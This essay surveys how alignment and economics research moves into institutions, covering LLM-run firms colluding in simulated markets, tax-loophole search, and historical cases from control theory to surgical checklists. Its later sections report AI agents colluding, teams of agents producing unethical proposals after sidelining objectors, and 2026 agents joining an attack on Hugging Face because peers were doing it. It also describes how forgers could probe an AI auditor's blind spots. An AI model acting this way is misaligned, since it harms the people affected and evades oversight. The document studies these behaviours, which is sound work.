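Competition law tries to stop companies from agreeing to keep prices high. A small market shows how large a fine this takes. Suppose two firms sell the same product, neither has any costs, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. If they make q₁ and q₂ units, the first firm earns

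q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂)

Each firm's best output is (12 − q)/2, where q is its rival's output. When each makes 4 units, neither can earn more by changing its output alone. The price is then 4, and each firm earns a profit of 16. If they agree to make only 3 units each, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18.

Colluding therefore earns each firm an extra 2 per round, so the expected fine per round must exceed 2 to deter it. If the authority catches colluding firms in one round out of four, the fine must exceed 8. Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in general in 1968.

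A firm could also cheat its partner by making 4.5 units while the other kept to 3, which would earn it 20.25 that round. Collusion is easier to sustain when firms compete repeatedly, because each can punish the other's cheating in later rounds.

In the simulated markets of *Institutional AI*, language models ran both firms. Each firm could make two products, and when the firms colluded, each usually took over one product. The researchers used three models in six pairings and ran 90 games under each of three conditions. The first had no rule against collusion. The second added a written ban to the models' instructions. In the third, a program monitored the published quantities and market shares and applied penalties from a published list. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of a round's profit, and ended with a temporary ban from the market.

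Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of games without a rule, 44 percent under the written ban, and 5.6 percent with penalties. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average under the written ban.

The penalties worked, but not purely as a threat. The program issued 427 fines in 90 games, and firms in 81 of those games received at least one warning or penalty. The study measured collusion mainly by how concentrated the market was and how far each firm specialised, and the enforcement program monitored the same things. A firm could therefore have learned to look competitive without lowering its prices. Total profits fell by 16 percent, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show whether customers paid less. The researchers mention Goodhart's law as a danger and plan to test whether firms can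 game the thresholds.

A competition authority that deals with human executives would learn little from these results, since it already knows that a ban needs enforcement. They could matter more where companies let AI systems set prices. An authority could then test a draft rule on the same models the companies use, so it would have less reason to worry about whether the simulated firms resemble the real ones.

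The choice of market rule can matter as much as the penalty. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a study in which learning programs bid against each other in repeated auctions. The programs colluded more often when winners paid their own bid than when winners paid the second-highest bid. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first kind of auction more competitive. A government that sells timber or licences every year could check both findings in its own records.

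### Searching tax law for loopholes

A simulated worker can exploit only the rules that someone has programmed, but many real loopholes come from how several written rules interact. Suppose one section of a law taxes large gifts but not loans, and another lets a lender cancel a loan without tax. A parent could then give a child $1 million tax-free by lending the money and canceling the loan the next day.

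*Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (2023) suggested that language models could scan legal texts for outdated rules and for cases the law doesn't cover. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on strategies for reducing US taxes. The models had to check whether some strategies worked, fill in missing parts of others, and invent complete strategies. One model found a strategy that appeared to be new. This is better evidence for the original hope than the income-shifting in the AI Economist, which economists already understood.

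*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) adds a more reliable kind of reasoning by translating legal language into a formal one that planning software can read. The software could then search for a sequence of permitted steps, such as a loan followed by its cancellation, that avoids the tax. The translation must be accurate, because an error could hide a real loophole or create one that doesn't exist in the law. The paper also notes that only a handful of studies have looked for loopholes in advance, while several others try to detect avoidance that has already happened.

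No legislature appears to have changed a tax law because of this work, although drafting offices could be using similar tools without announcing it. Tax advisers can run the same searches for loopholes. A legislature's main advantage is that it can search a bill before publishing it, when adding one sentence may be enough to close a loophole.

### Whether simulated people predict real ones

The best evidence for testing rules on simulated people comes from the shared pool game. In 2025, Koster and colleagues found that results for their simulated players overlapped closely with those for real players on total earnings, equality, the number of people still taking part and how long the pool lasted. The simulated players also predicted how people would behave under the simple rule, which wasn't in their training data. But all the participants came from the UK and the United States, and they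 played much the same game throughout.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, the model predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did.

Language models have done worse at imitating particular individuals. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared real people's answers in 19 studies with the answers of models given detailed information about each person. The correlation averaged only about 0.2, and the models' answers varied less than the people's. These flaws may not matter to a ministry estimating the average response to a fuel tax, but they matter much more when it is looking for loopholes, because a single unusually inventive accountant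 can find a scheme and sell it to thousands of clients.

Tacchetti and colleagues explain why even a good imitation can fail under a new rule. A program that copies people's past behaviour may not predict a sudden shift by a whole group, such as the jump in demand for telephones once enough people had one. A program that assumes people pursue their own interests depends on an estimate of what those interests are, and past behaviour often fits several estimates. People may also behave strategically if they know researchers will use their choices to design a rule. For example, taxi drivers in a trial of road charges might drive less than usual to make the charge look harmful.

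The method is also circular, because researchers need realistic simulated people to design a good rule, but can't observe how real people behave under that rule until they have it. One solution is to start with a random rule and alternate between watching people and improving the rule. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven rounds this produced a rule more popular than strong rivals designed by humans. Repeated changes are practical in an online game, where players can get a new rule every week, but a government can't change its tax system seven times to find a good one.

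### Signs that a rule won't transfer

The clearest warning sign is that a rule does well only with the simulated people it was trained on. A ministry can check for this by testing the rule on simulated people built differently, for example from another country's data or by another research team. The sharing rule that DeepMind trained on purely selfish players would have failed this test, because players who imitated real people would have stopped contributing.

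A rule is also suspect if small changes to the simulation reverse its advantage. Suppose a new parking charge beats the old one when drivers value their time at $20 an hour but loses when they value it at $15. The city then needs a better estimate of what drivers' time is worth before it relies on the simulation. The same applies if the ranking changes with the number of drivers or the weight the city gives to poorer ones.

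Before a trial, the researchers should publish the simulation's predictions. If they predict that the charge will cut the number of cars by 20 percent and it falls by only 5 percent, the simulated drivers didn't behave like real ones, even if the charge still works better than the old one. The city should also look for behaviour that never appeared in the simulation, such as parking just outside the zone, and could pay a few people to find ways around the charge.

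Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Koster and colleagues suggest starting where experiments are safe, such as in amusement park queues. Visitors who found a way to jump the queue would do little harm, and the park could change the rule the next morning.

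## How earlier research moved into government, markets and medicine

Most alignment methods are too new for anyone to know whether institutions would keep using them, but older research has a longer record. Since the 1950s, governments have borrowed engineers' methods for steering machines and military analysts' methods for comparing weapons. Hospitals have borrowed a theorem about swapping houses and pilots' pre-flight checklists, and companies have borrowed betting markets. Some of these methods became routine and others fell out of use within a few years, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what alignment research would need to be useful.

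### Steering an economy like an aircraft

Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a moving system on target. Its basic tool is negative feedback, in which a controller measures how far the system has drifted and pushes it back. An autopilot, for example, lowers the nose of a plane that has climbed too high. Optimal control, a later development, calculates the series of corrections that minimizes the total penalty for drifting.

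Economists took up these methods quickly. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) traces the transfer from a 1954 paper by A. W. Phillips, who had trained as an engineer, to the spread of optimal control in the 1960s. In economics, equations for spending, prices and employment take the place of the aircraft, and the controls are government spending, taxes and the money supply. Economists usually scored outcomes by squaring each miss from a target and adding up the squares, so a lower score was better. If the targets are 4 percent unemployment and 2 percent inflation, then unemployment of 6 percent with inflation of 3 percent scores 2² + 1² = 5. Cutting unemployment to 5 percent while inflation rises to 3.5 percent would lower the score to 1² + 1.5² = 3.25, so a planner would do it.

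Kendrick (1976), in *Applications of Control Theory to Macroeconomics*, counted about 50 models to which researchers had applied control theory, covering eight countries. The largest had more than 300 equations. The Federal Reserve Board cosponsored a conference on the subject in Washington in 1974, according to *Introduction to Stochastic Control Applications* (Chow, 1975). The Fed's staff were already giving policymakers a "menu" of simulations, and some economists wanted to replace it with a single policy calculated by optimal control.

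The benefits appeared only in simulations. In the studies Kendrick compared, the calculated policies generally produced less unemployment and more inflation than the country had actually experienced. This looked like a good result for the Eisenhower years, but for the Kennedy years it was only slightly better than the usual trade-off between unemployment and inflation. The calculations took little account of uncertainty and assumed that one person made every decision, whereas the President, Congress and the Fed share those decisions. Kendrick also warned that announcing a policy could change people's behaviour so that the policy was no longer the best one.

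### People who anticipate the policy

That last problem did the most damage. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that the large economic models made good short-term forecasts, but argued that they were useless for comparing policies because their equations described how people had behaved under the old policy.

One of his examples was consumer spending. Suppose households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income they expect to keep getting. A model fitted to years of steady pay rises would predict that a one-off tax rebate of $1,000 will raise spending by $900. But households know they won't get the rebate again. If they spread it over 20 years, they will spend only about $50 of it in the first year. Simulated economies whose workers learn, like those in the AI Economist, are partly meant to address this criticism.

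Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that optimal control would fail even if the government understood the economy perfectly and everyone agreed on its goals. Their example is a flood plain where nobody should build. The government says it won't pay for dams there, but people know that building dams will be sensible once enough houses exist, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. The government makes the best choice available at each date, but the result is worse than if it had banned the houses at the start.

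The two economists set out to show that optimal control could work when people's forecasts are right on average. Partly because of criticism from a colleague, Christopher Sims, they concluded instead that there was no way to apply it.

### Deriving the inflation problem

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the argument about inflation into a short formula. The government's loss in each period is

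L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures the benefit of surprise inflation. Surprise inflation can help because firms and workers have already agreed on prices and wages. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour costs firms less than they had planned, so they hire more people.

Let a = 1 and b = 2, so that L = π²/2 − 2(π − πᵉ). When the government chooses π, people have already formed their expectations, so πᵉ is fixed. As inflation rises, the loss changes at a rate of π − 2, which is negative while π is below 2. The government therefore minimizes its loss by choosing π = 2, whatever people expected.

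But people can do the same calculation. They expect inflation of 2, so nobody is surprised, and the loss is 2²/2 = 2. If a law had bound the government to zero inflation, people would have expected zero and the loss would have been 0. The government does best of all if people believe a promise of zero and it then breaks the promise:

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
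| The government chooses freely each period | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A binding commitment to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A broken promise that people believed | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A better model of the economy or a faster computer wouldn't help a government that chooses freely, because 2 is already its best choice each time. Engineers had never had to deal with this problem, because an aircraft's wings respond to the controls the same way whatever the pilot plans to do next.

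Barro and Gordon also asked whether a good reputation could replace a law. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect inflation of 2 for one period, and that the government weights next period's losses at 90 percent of today's. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the government 2 now and loses it 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 later, so nobody would believe the promise. The lowest inflation rate the government could credibly promise is 2 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.1. Reputation can therefore keep inflation nearly as low as a law would when the government is patient, but it is much less effective when the government expects to lose the next election.

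The Nobel committee's background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 prize presents this time consistency problem as one that affects many policy decisions, including taxes. The problem also gave governments a reason to limit their own discretion. New Zealand in 1989 and the United Kingdom in 1997 gave their central banks the power to set interest rates in pursuit of an inflation target, though high inflation in earlier decades was probably just as important a reason for these changes.

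### What control theory contributed later

Chatelain and Ralf think the critics overstated their case. They argue that Lucas, Kydland and Prescott were taking sides in an old dispute about whether governments should follow fixed rules, and used only the parts of control theory that suited their side. The three economists kept using control theory to model households and firms while rejecting it for governments. Economists were also slow to adopt robust control, which looks for policies that work tolerably well even if the model is somewhat wrong.

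Feedback returned with a rule that the economist John Taylor published in 1993. In its original form, the central bank's interest rate is

i = π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y + 2

where y is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its normal level. With inflation at 2 percent and normal output, the rate is 4 percent. If inflation rises to 4 percent, the rate rises to 7 percent, which slows the economy and brings inflation back down. People can learn this rule and expect the bank to follow it, so it avoids much of the trouble with free choice. Taylor has called the years before, when few economists did practical work of this sort, a "dark age".

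Optimal control also returned, in a smaller role. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*, explain that staff had for some time regularly shown the Fed's policy committee interest-rate paths calculated this way. Their model assumes that investors and firms understand the policy and react to it. Under the September 2012 outlook, the calculated path kept rates near zero for three quarters longer than policymakers' own projections implied. With a revised model and the late 2014 outlook, rates rose earlier on the calculated path than in the projections.

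Brayton and colleagues urged caution because of this sensitivity, and central banks still rely heavily on judgement. Svensson and Tetlow (2005), in *Optimal Policy Projections*, offered a way to build that judgement into the calculation. The commitment problem also remains. The path calculated in 2012 depended on a promise to let inflation later run slightly above 2 percent, and by 2016 policymakers would have had a reason to break that promise.

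### The Pentagon's budgeting system

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, developed systems analysis. They compared ways of reaching a military goal by what each would cost and achieve. In 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his comptroller Charles Hitch, who had run RAND's economics division, turned the method into the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS.

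Before then, each armed service had largely planned its own spending. PPBS grouped weapons by purpose, so the Navy's missile submarines appeared in the same programme as the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. McNamara could compare how much each would add to deterrence for another billion dollars. The system also gave his office power it wanted over the services' budgeting, which President Kennedy distrusted and wanted civilians to control.

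In August 1965 President Johnson extended PPBS to most federal departments and agencies, according to Staats's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Perspective on Planning-Programming-Budgeting* (1968). Departments had to define their main objectives, analyse alternative ways of reaching them, and plan spending several years ahead. Held (1966) notes in *PPBS comes to Washington* that they first used the system in May 1966, in their plans for a budget year that was still fourteen months away.

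Analysts at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare estimated that a campaign to get people to wear seat belts would cost $87 for each death it prevented, while screening for cervical cancer would cost about $3,500. The seat belt estimate assumed that a campaign would change drivers' habits. But in 1974 Robertson and colleagues reported an experiment in which some households in one town saw television messages about seat belts for nine months and others didn't. The messages had no measurable effect on whether people wore seat belts.

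In 1971 the Nixon administration stopped requiring civilian agencies to submit PPBS documents. Nobody had compared similar agencies with and without PPBS, so its effect on the quality of decisions is unknown. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued in 1969 that no one knew how to do what the order demanded. The Defense Department had trained analysts and a secretary who used their work, while many civilian agencies had neither. Their goals were also harder to compare. A missile and a bomber can destroy the same target, but it is much less clear how to weigh a job-training scheme against school lunches.

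Congress was another obstacle because it voted money through committees that were each responsible for particular agencies, and they had little use for a table organised by national objectives. In a 1997 review of past budget reforms, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, listed the failure to connect the executive branch's planning with Congress's spending decisions among the past mistakes that a new law on performance was meant to avoid.

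Still, the system was not a complete failure. GAO's *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977) calls its fate a "metamorphosis" rather than a "death", because budget officials had learned that requiring explicit analysis was useful and kept doing it. The Congressional Research Service (2005) treats PPBS as one of several attempts at performance budgeting since the Second World War. The Pentagon kept its own version for decades, although in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing it.

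### Matching patients with kidneys

A healthy person can live with one kidney, and many patients who need a kidney have a relative willing to donate one. Often the relative's blood or tissue type is incompatible with the patient's. If two such pairs are compatible with each other, each donor can give a kidney to the other donor's relative.

The theory for arranging this came from a 1974 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf about people who each own a house and may prefer someone else's. The paper describes a method called top trading cycles, which Shapley and Scarf credited to David Gale. Everyone points to the owner of the house they like best. If you follow the pointing from person to person, you eventually return to someone you have already passed, which gives a cycle. Everyone in the cycle moves into the house they pointed to and leaves the market, and the rest repeat the process.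 No group of owners could do better by trading only among themselves, and Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that nobody gains by lying about which house they prefer.

In 2004 Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed a version for kidneys. Doctors had suggested swaps as early as 1986 and had already carried out a few, so what the economists added was a way to organise them on a large scale. They then worked with surgeons in New England, including Francis Delmonico, to set up a regional exchange.

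The surgeons objected to long cycles. The law doesn't allow contracts that force someone to give up a kidney, so a donor could withdraw once his own relative had received one. All the operations in a swap therefore had to happen at the same time. Two pairs need four operating rooms and four surgical teams, and five pairs would need ten of each. The economists then worked out the best way to arrange swaps involving only two pairs each.

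That limit rules out some useful exchanges. Suppose the first donor suits only the second patient, the second donor suits only the third, and the third suits only the first. No two pairs can swap, but a three-way exchange would give all three patients a kidney. The economists later calculated that allowing three-way exchanges would provide most of the benefit of longer ones, and hospitals began to perform three-way exchanges.

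The surgeon Michael Rees made another improvement in 2007, when he started a chain with a donor who had no particular patient in mind. Each patient received a kidney before their relative gave one to a stranger. If a donor backed out, the next pair would be disappointed but would still have a kidney to trade. The operations therefore no longer had to be simultaneous, and the chain led to ten transplants in eight months.

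Kidney exchanges are a clear case of a theorem leading to an institution with a measured benefit. By the late 2010s, they accounted for roughly 1,000 transplants a year in the United States. The number of extra transplants is smaller, because some of those patients would eventually have received a kidney from a deceased donor.

Kidney exchange also has an unsolved problem. Hospitals can arrange easy swaps themselves and send only their difficult patients to a national exchange, which leaves it with fewer useful donors. The original theory prevented patients from gaining by lying, but it had no way to prevent hospitals from holding patients back. Agarwal, Ashlagi, Azevedo and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, estimated that fixing this and related failures would increase the number of exchange transplants by 30 to 63 percent.

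### Checklists in the operating theatre

In 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed on take-off because the crew had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. The US Army's pilots began using short checklists, which later became standard in aviation. In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item version for surgery. The team stops at three points during an operation to check, for example, the patient's identity, whether she has had her antibiotics, and whether any sponges are still inside her.

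Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of serious complications from 11 to 7 percent. The study had no comparison hospitals, so some of the fall could have had other causes, including staff knowing they were being watched.

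Many governments acted before there was better evidence. Ontario told its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported using it almost every time. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a fall in the odds of death of up to about 20 percent, but they rule out anything close to the near-halving found in 2009.

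The most likely explanation is that many teams filled in the form without doing the checks, since it is easy to tick a box for a check that was never done. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. The records reported full compliance for all of them, but teams completed an average of about 4 of the 13 checks. Three months may also have been too short for teams to learn a new routine, and Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent than some of those in the 2009 study.

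Later studies give some support to this explanation. In a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, Haugen and colleagues (2015) found that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent when teams introduced the checklist with training, though the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals volunteered for a long programme that helped each one adapt the list to its operating theatres. By 2013 their death rate after surgery had fallen from 3.38 to 2.84 percent, while the rate at the state's other hospitals had risen slightly. Hospitals that volunteer may be better run in other ways, so the programme probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

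### Betting on a company's deadlines

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a new product is ready by the end of June. If it trades at 35 cents, that suggests traders see about a 35 percent chance. An engineer who thinks the real chance is 20 percent can sell at 35 cents and expect to make 15 cents on each contract. Her selling pushes the price down towards 20 cents, so the market price takes in what she knows without her having to tell her boss that the project is late.

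Economists had studied prediction markets on elections, and several companies tried them for forecasting sales and deadlines. At Hewlett-Packard in the late 1990s, Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott ran markets on future sales. The markets were more accurate than the company's official forecasts in six of the eight cases where both were available. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a company they didn't name. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error as much as 25 percent lower than experts' forecasts, although traders at Google and Ford were somewhat too optimistic.

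Because the errors are squared, a 25 percent reduction shrinks a typical error by only about 13 percent. A team whose estimates usually missed by 30 days would miss by 26. This is still a useful gain for a very cheap method, and companies spend a great deal on forecasts that are no better.

Few of the companies that tried internal prediction markets kept them. Hewlett-Packard didn't make its market a regular part of planning, and Google's first market closed after several years, though employees started another in 2020. The economist Robin Hanson, who has promoted prediction markets since the late 1980s, blames office politics. A manager who has promised the board a June launch can blame bad luck if she misses the date, but that excuse is much weaker if everyone saw the price of a contract on a June launch fall to 20 cents in March. She may also want her team to believe in the deadline so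 that they work harder.

Companies may also have closed these markets for less cynical reasons. Many had few active traders, and people who were busy or had nothing to gain soon stopped trading. Some questions didn't inform any decision, so a better answer was of little use. Companies rarely publish their reasons for closing a market, so it is hard to tell how much each of these mattered. But some markets closed even though they beat the official forecast, so accuracy alone was not enough to keep them open.

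### What separates success from failure

| Method | How people can undermine it | Task | Who adapted it | Did those in charge want the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal control | By anticipating the policy | A whole economy | Economists, and later central bank staff | Yes, but they had reasons to break commitments |
| PPBS | By treating it as paperwork | Whole budgets | Analysts at the Pentagon; elsewhere, agencies under orders | McNamara did; Congress had little use for it |
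| Kidney exchange | By keeping easy matches inside a hospital | Deciding who gives to whom | Economists and surgeons together | Mostly |
| Surgical checklist | By ticking boxes without checking | A few minutes of each operation | Local teams in the best results | It varied between hospitals |
| Prediction markets | By ignoring the price | A single forecast | Economists and keen employees | Often not |

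Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and it is easy to find reasons for an outcome once you know it. The conditions also overlap. Kidney exchange had a narrow task, willing partners and leaders who wanted transplants, so we can't tell whether it would have survived if one of these conditions had been missing.

A method can still work when people behave strategically, if its designers plan for that behaviour. Top trading cycles gave patients no reason to lie, and control theory became useful again once its models included people's expectations. Problems came from behaviour the designers had left out, such as hospitals keeping their easy matches. Alignment researchers have an advantage because they already study systems that exploit flaws in their rewards, but a rule they have tested only on AI systems may not account for what people do after reading it.

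A narrow task helps because people can agree on what counts as success and measure it quickly. A surgeon knows within hours whether a transplanted kidney works, while economists still argue about policies from the 1970s. Prediction markets also had a narrow task, so having one isn't enough on its own. On this evidence, using debate to check whether a single invoice is genuine would be a better first use of alignment research than developing a general theory of how to align a ministry.

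The people who adapt a method need to know where it will be used. The kidney-exchange economists learned from surgeons that using ten operating rooms wasn't feasible, and they changed their mathematics to fit. Johnson's order gave civilian agencies a system designed around weapons and less than a year to start using it. Alignment researchers would need partners such as court clerks or hospital managers from the start, at least to find substitutes for steps that require copying or resetting a system.

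The last condition is that the people in charge want what the method produces. McNamara wanted figures that let him overrule generals, and PPBS lasted longest in his department. Managers who had already promised a launch date had less use for an accurate market forecast of it. An alignment method for setting targets that are hard to game would appeal much more to a minister who wants to know how her schools are doing than to one whose good results come from gaming.

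## Using AI systems inside institutions, and whose goals they serve

Officials can use an AI system without learning the theory behind it, so tools may spread through institutions faster than ideas or procedures do. Someone still has to decide what the tool is for. A minister could use an AI auditor to find out how her schools are doing, or only to look for faults in those her opponents run.

### The case for AI-assisted governance

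Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting software, argues in *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* that AI could greatly improve the governance of organisations in the next few decades. Organisations might even reach superhuman standards, such as avoiding lies and corruption with 99.99 percent reliability. He has AI companies partly in mind, since they are well placed to develop AI governance tools and regulators could give them reasons to do so. He adds that the public may need such tools to make sure those companies behave well.

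If 99.99 percent honesty is measured per statement, a ministry that makes 50,000 statements a year would still lie about five times. Testers could check an AI adviser against that standard with about 30,000 trial statements, but they could never test a finance minister this way. Even a reliable adviser doesn't make a ministry reliable if the minister can ignore its advice or withhold facts from it.

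In the discussion of his essay, Gooen described AI systems that advise executives and politicians, while separate auditors use their own AI tools to check on them. He didn't propose to replace leaders, and he could even imagine governments employing more people.

One commenter doubted that a lack of technology holds institutions back. Senior leaders could already put probabilities on their forecasts without AI, but office politics usually stops them, much as it helped to close companies' prediction markets. The commenter thought reformers should first make good governance serve the interests of influential people. This objection is stronger against advisers than against auditors, because a legislature can impose an auditor on a leader who could ignore an adviser.

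Another commenter worried that AI might replace government officials. A government needs thousands of them to carry out its policies and report what is happening, and this dependence may stop some terrible ideas from going ahead. Gooen replied that small bureaucracies often behave better than large ones, and that start-ups tend to get worse as they grow. Someone answered that successful start-ups begin with unusually good leaders and then hire more ordinary ones, whereas governments inherit checks that took centuries to develop.

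### What early deployments have measured

One of the best tests comes from Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, read clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, but the clinician made the final decision. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI reported results from nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. Clinicians also left many red warnings unresolved until managers coached them. Similarly, hospitals that introduced surgical checklists without training got little benefit from them.

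Results from government are weaker. In a British government trial published in 2025, some 20,000 civil servants had access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. In September 2025 the Cabinet Office announced a tool that checks draft policies for ways fraudsters could exploit them. The Cabinet Office said the tool could cut the time needed to identify these risks by 80 percent, but a faster search may still miss important ones.

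Nobody compared these tools with versions built without alignment research, so the results mostly show the value of AI progress in general. The case for AI auditors still depends largely on theory, because no audit office appears to have published a test as thorough as Penda's.

### An auditor that checks every claim

Suppose a tax office receives 100,000 expense claims a year. A false claim gains the cheat $1,000, and the penalty is $10,000 if the office catches it. If the office checks a share p of the claims and a check always finds the truth, cheating doesn't pay when

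p × 10,000 > 1,000

The office therefore needs to check somewhat more than 10 percent of claims. (If it also takes back the $1,000, the threshold falls to about 9 percent.) Each human check costs $200, so checking 12 percent of the claims costs $2.4 million.

An AI auditor that costs $1 per claim could check all 100,000 claims for $100,000. Even if it caught only one false claim in five, a $10,000 penalty for each one caught would make the expected penalty $2,000, twice the $1,000 a cheat stands to gain.

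Now suppose the AI auditor always misses one kind of forged receipt. Every copy of the auditor misses it, so anyone who knows this can cheat without risk. If all 100,000 claimants did so, the office would lose $100 million. Human inspectors also miss forgeries, but they don't all miss the same ones. If nine in ten inspectors would notice this forgery and the office checks 12 percent of claims, the expected penalty is 0.12 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $1,080, which is still just enough to deter someone from forging a receipt to gain $1,000.

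A forger who can get hold of the same model can also search for forgeries it misses by testing thousands on his own computer. He submits only one that passes, so the office never sees the failed attempts.

The office could add human checks, but to deter someone who knows the blind spot it would have to check more than 10 percent of claims by hand, and the savings would disappear. A cheaper option is to keep all the old claims. Suppose inspectors check only 1 percent, and 500 people use the forgery. The chance that inspectors find at least one of them is

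1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The office can then correct the AI auditor and rerun it on every claim it has received, if the law allows it to reopen them. This works well against a trick that a dishonest accountant sells to hundreds of clients, but a forger who keeps his trick to himself still has only a 1 percent chance of being found each year.

A second AI auditor, perhaps one that argues against the first in a debate, would help only if the two made different mistakes. Red teams could also search for blind spots before the forgers do, and alignment research might deserve some of the credit for a better tool. But red teams can't expect to find every blind spot. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects mathematical results suggesting that no general procedure can certify how an AI system will behave in every situation. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst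 cases, and a system's behavior on a narrow task such as checking receipts may be much easier to verify.

### When aligned agents form an organisation

An institution that uses AI systems as staff will probably use many at once. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model.

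The researchers used 12 tasks in which doing well for the client could conflict with ethics. In ten, an AI consultancy wrote a business proposal in response to a request, and the researchers based these requests on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one of the other two, AI programmers built a news recommender from data that included fake articles. In the other, they built a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

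Agents in the consultancy had roles such as research director or web search intern. They emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to imagine the discussion. An AI judge scored each proposal for business value and for "ethics", meaning how well it followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

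With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business value but worse on ethics, where they scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point scale. Some of this gap came from refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score, but without refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing what kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average ethics rating was 0.72 for the single agents and 0.38 for the teams.

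One request came from a bank that wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 percent. The bank had noticed that it earned the most from poorer and minority customers who kept extending their loans. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed clearer fees and financial education. Its proposal scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team of agents proposed looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the bank against regulators. The team's proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

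Shen and colleagues trace the difference largely to how the teams split up their work. An agent that had to produce only financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was fair, while a single agent could see the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles objected, but their colleagues ignored them and later left them out of emails, so the agent writing the proposal heard mainly from those that had gone along with it. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had built a more balanced system itself.

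Because these agents had no careers to protect or credit to steal, the result supports John Wentworth's side of the argument about amplification. He expected organisations to lose important information even when everyone in them wants the same thing. Shen and colleagues also varied the size and structure of the consultancy across 90 versions, and found that structure made little difference to the result.

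The choice of model mattered much more. This table gives the single agents' lead on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude:

| Task | Lead with Opus 4.1 | Lead with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Better training of the individual model nearly closed the gap in two settings and left it unchanged in the third. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5 Mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Both Claude models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The scores also measure agreement with one company's principles, and most of the researchers work for that company. The study is still good evidence that testing each agent alone can miss what a team will do, so an agency that buys a team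 of AI caseworkers should test the whole team.

Agents also followed each other in a real incident in 2026, when OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called the attack a "misalignment incident". Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside what its developers intended, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

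### Direct and social alignment

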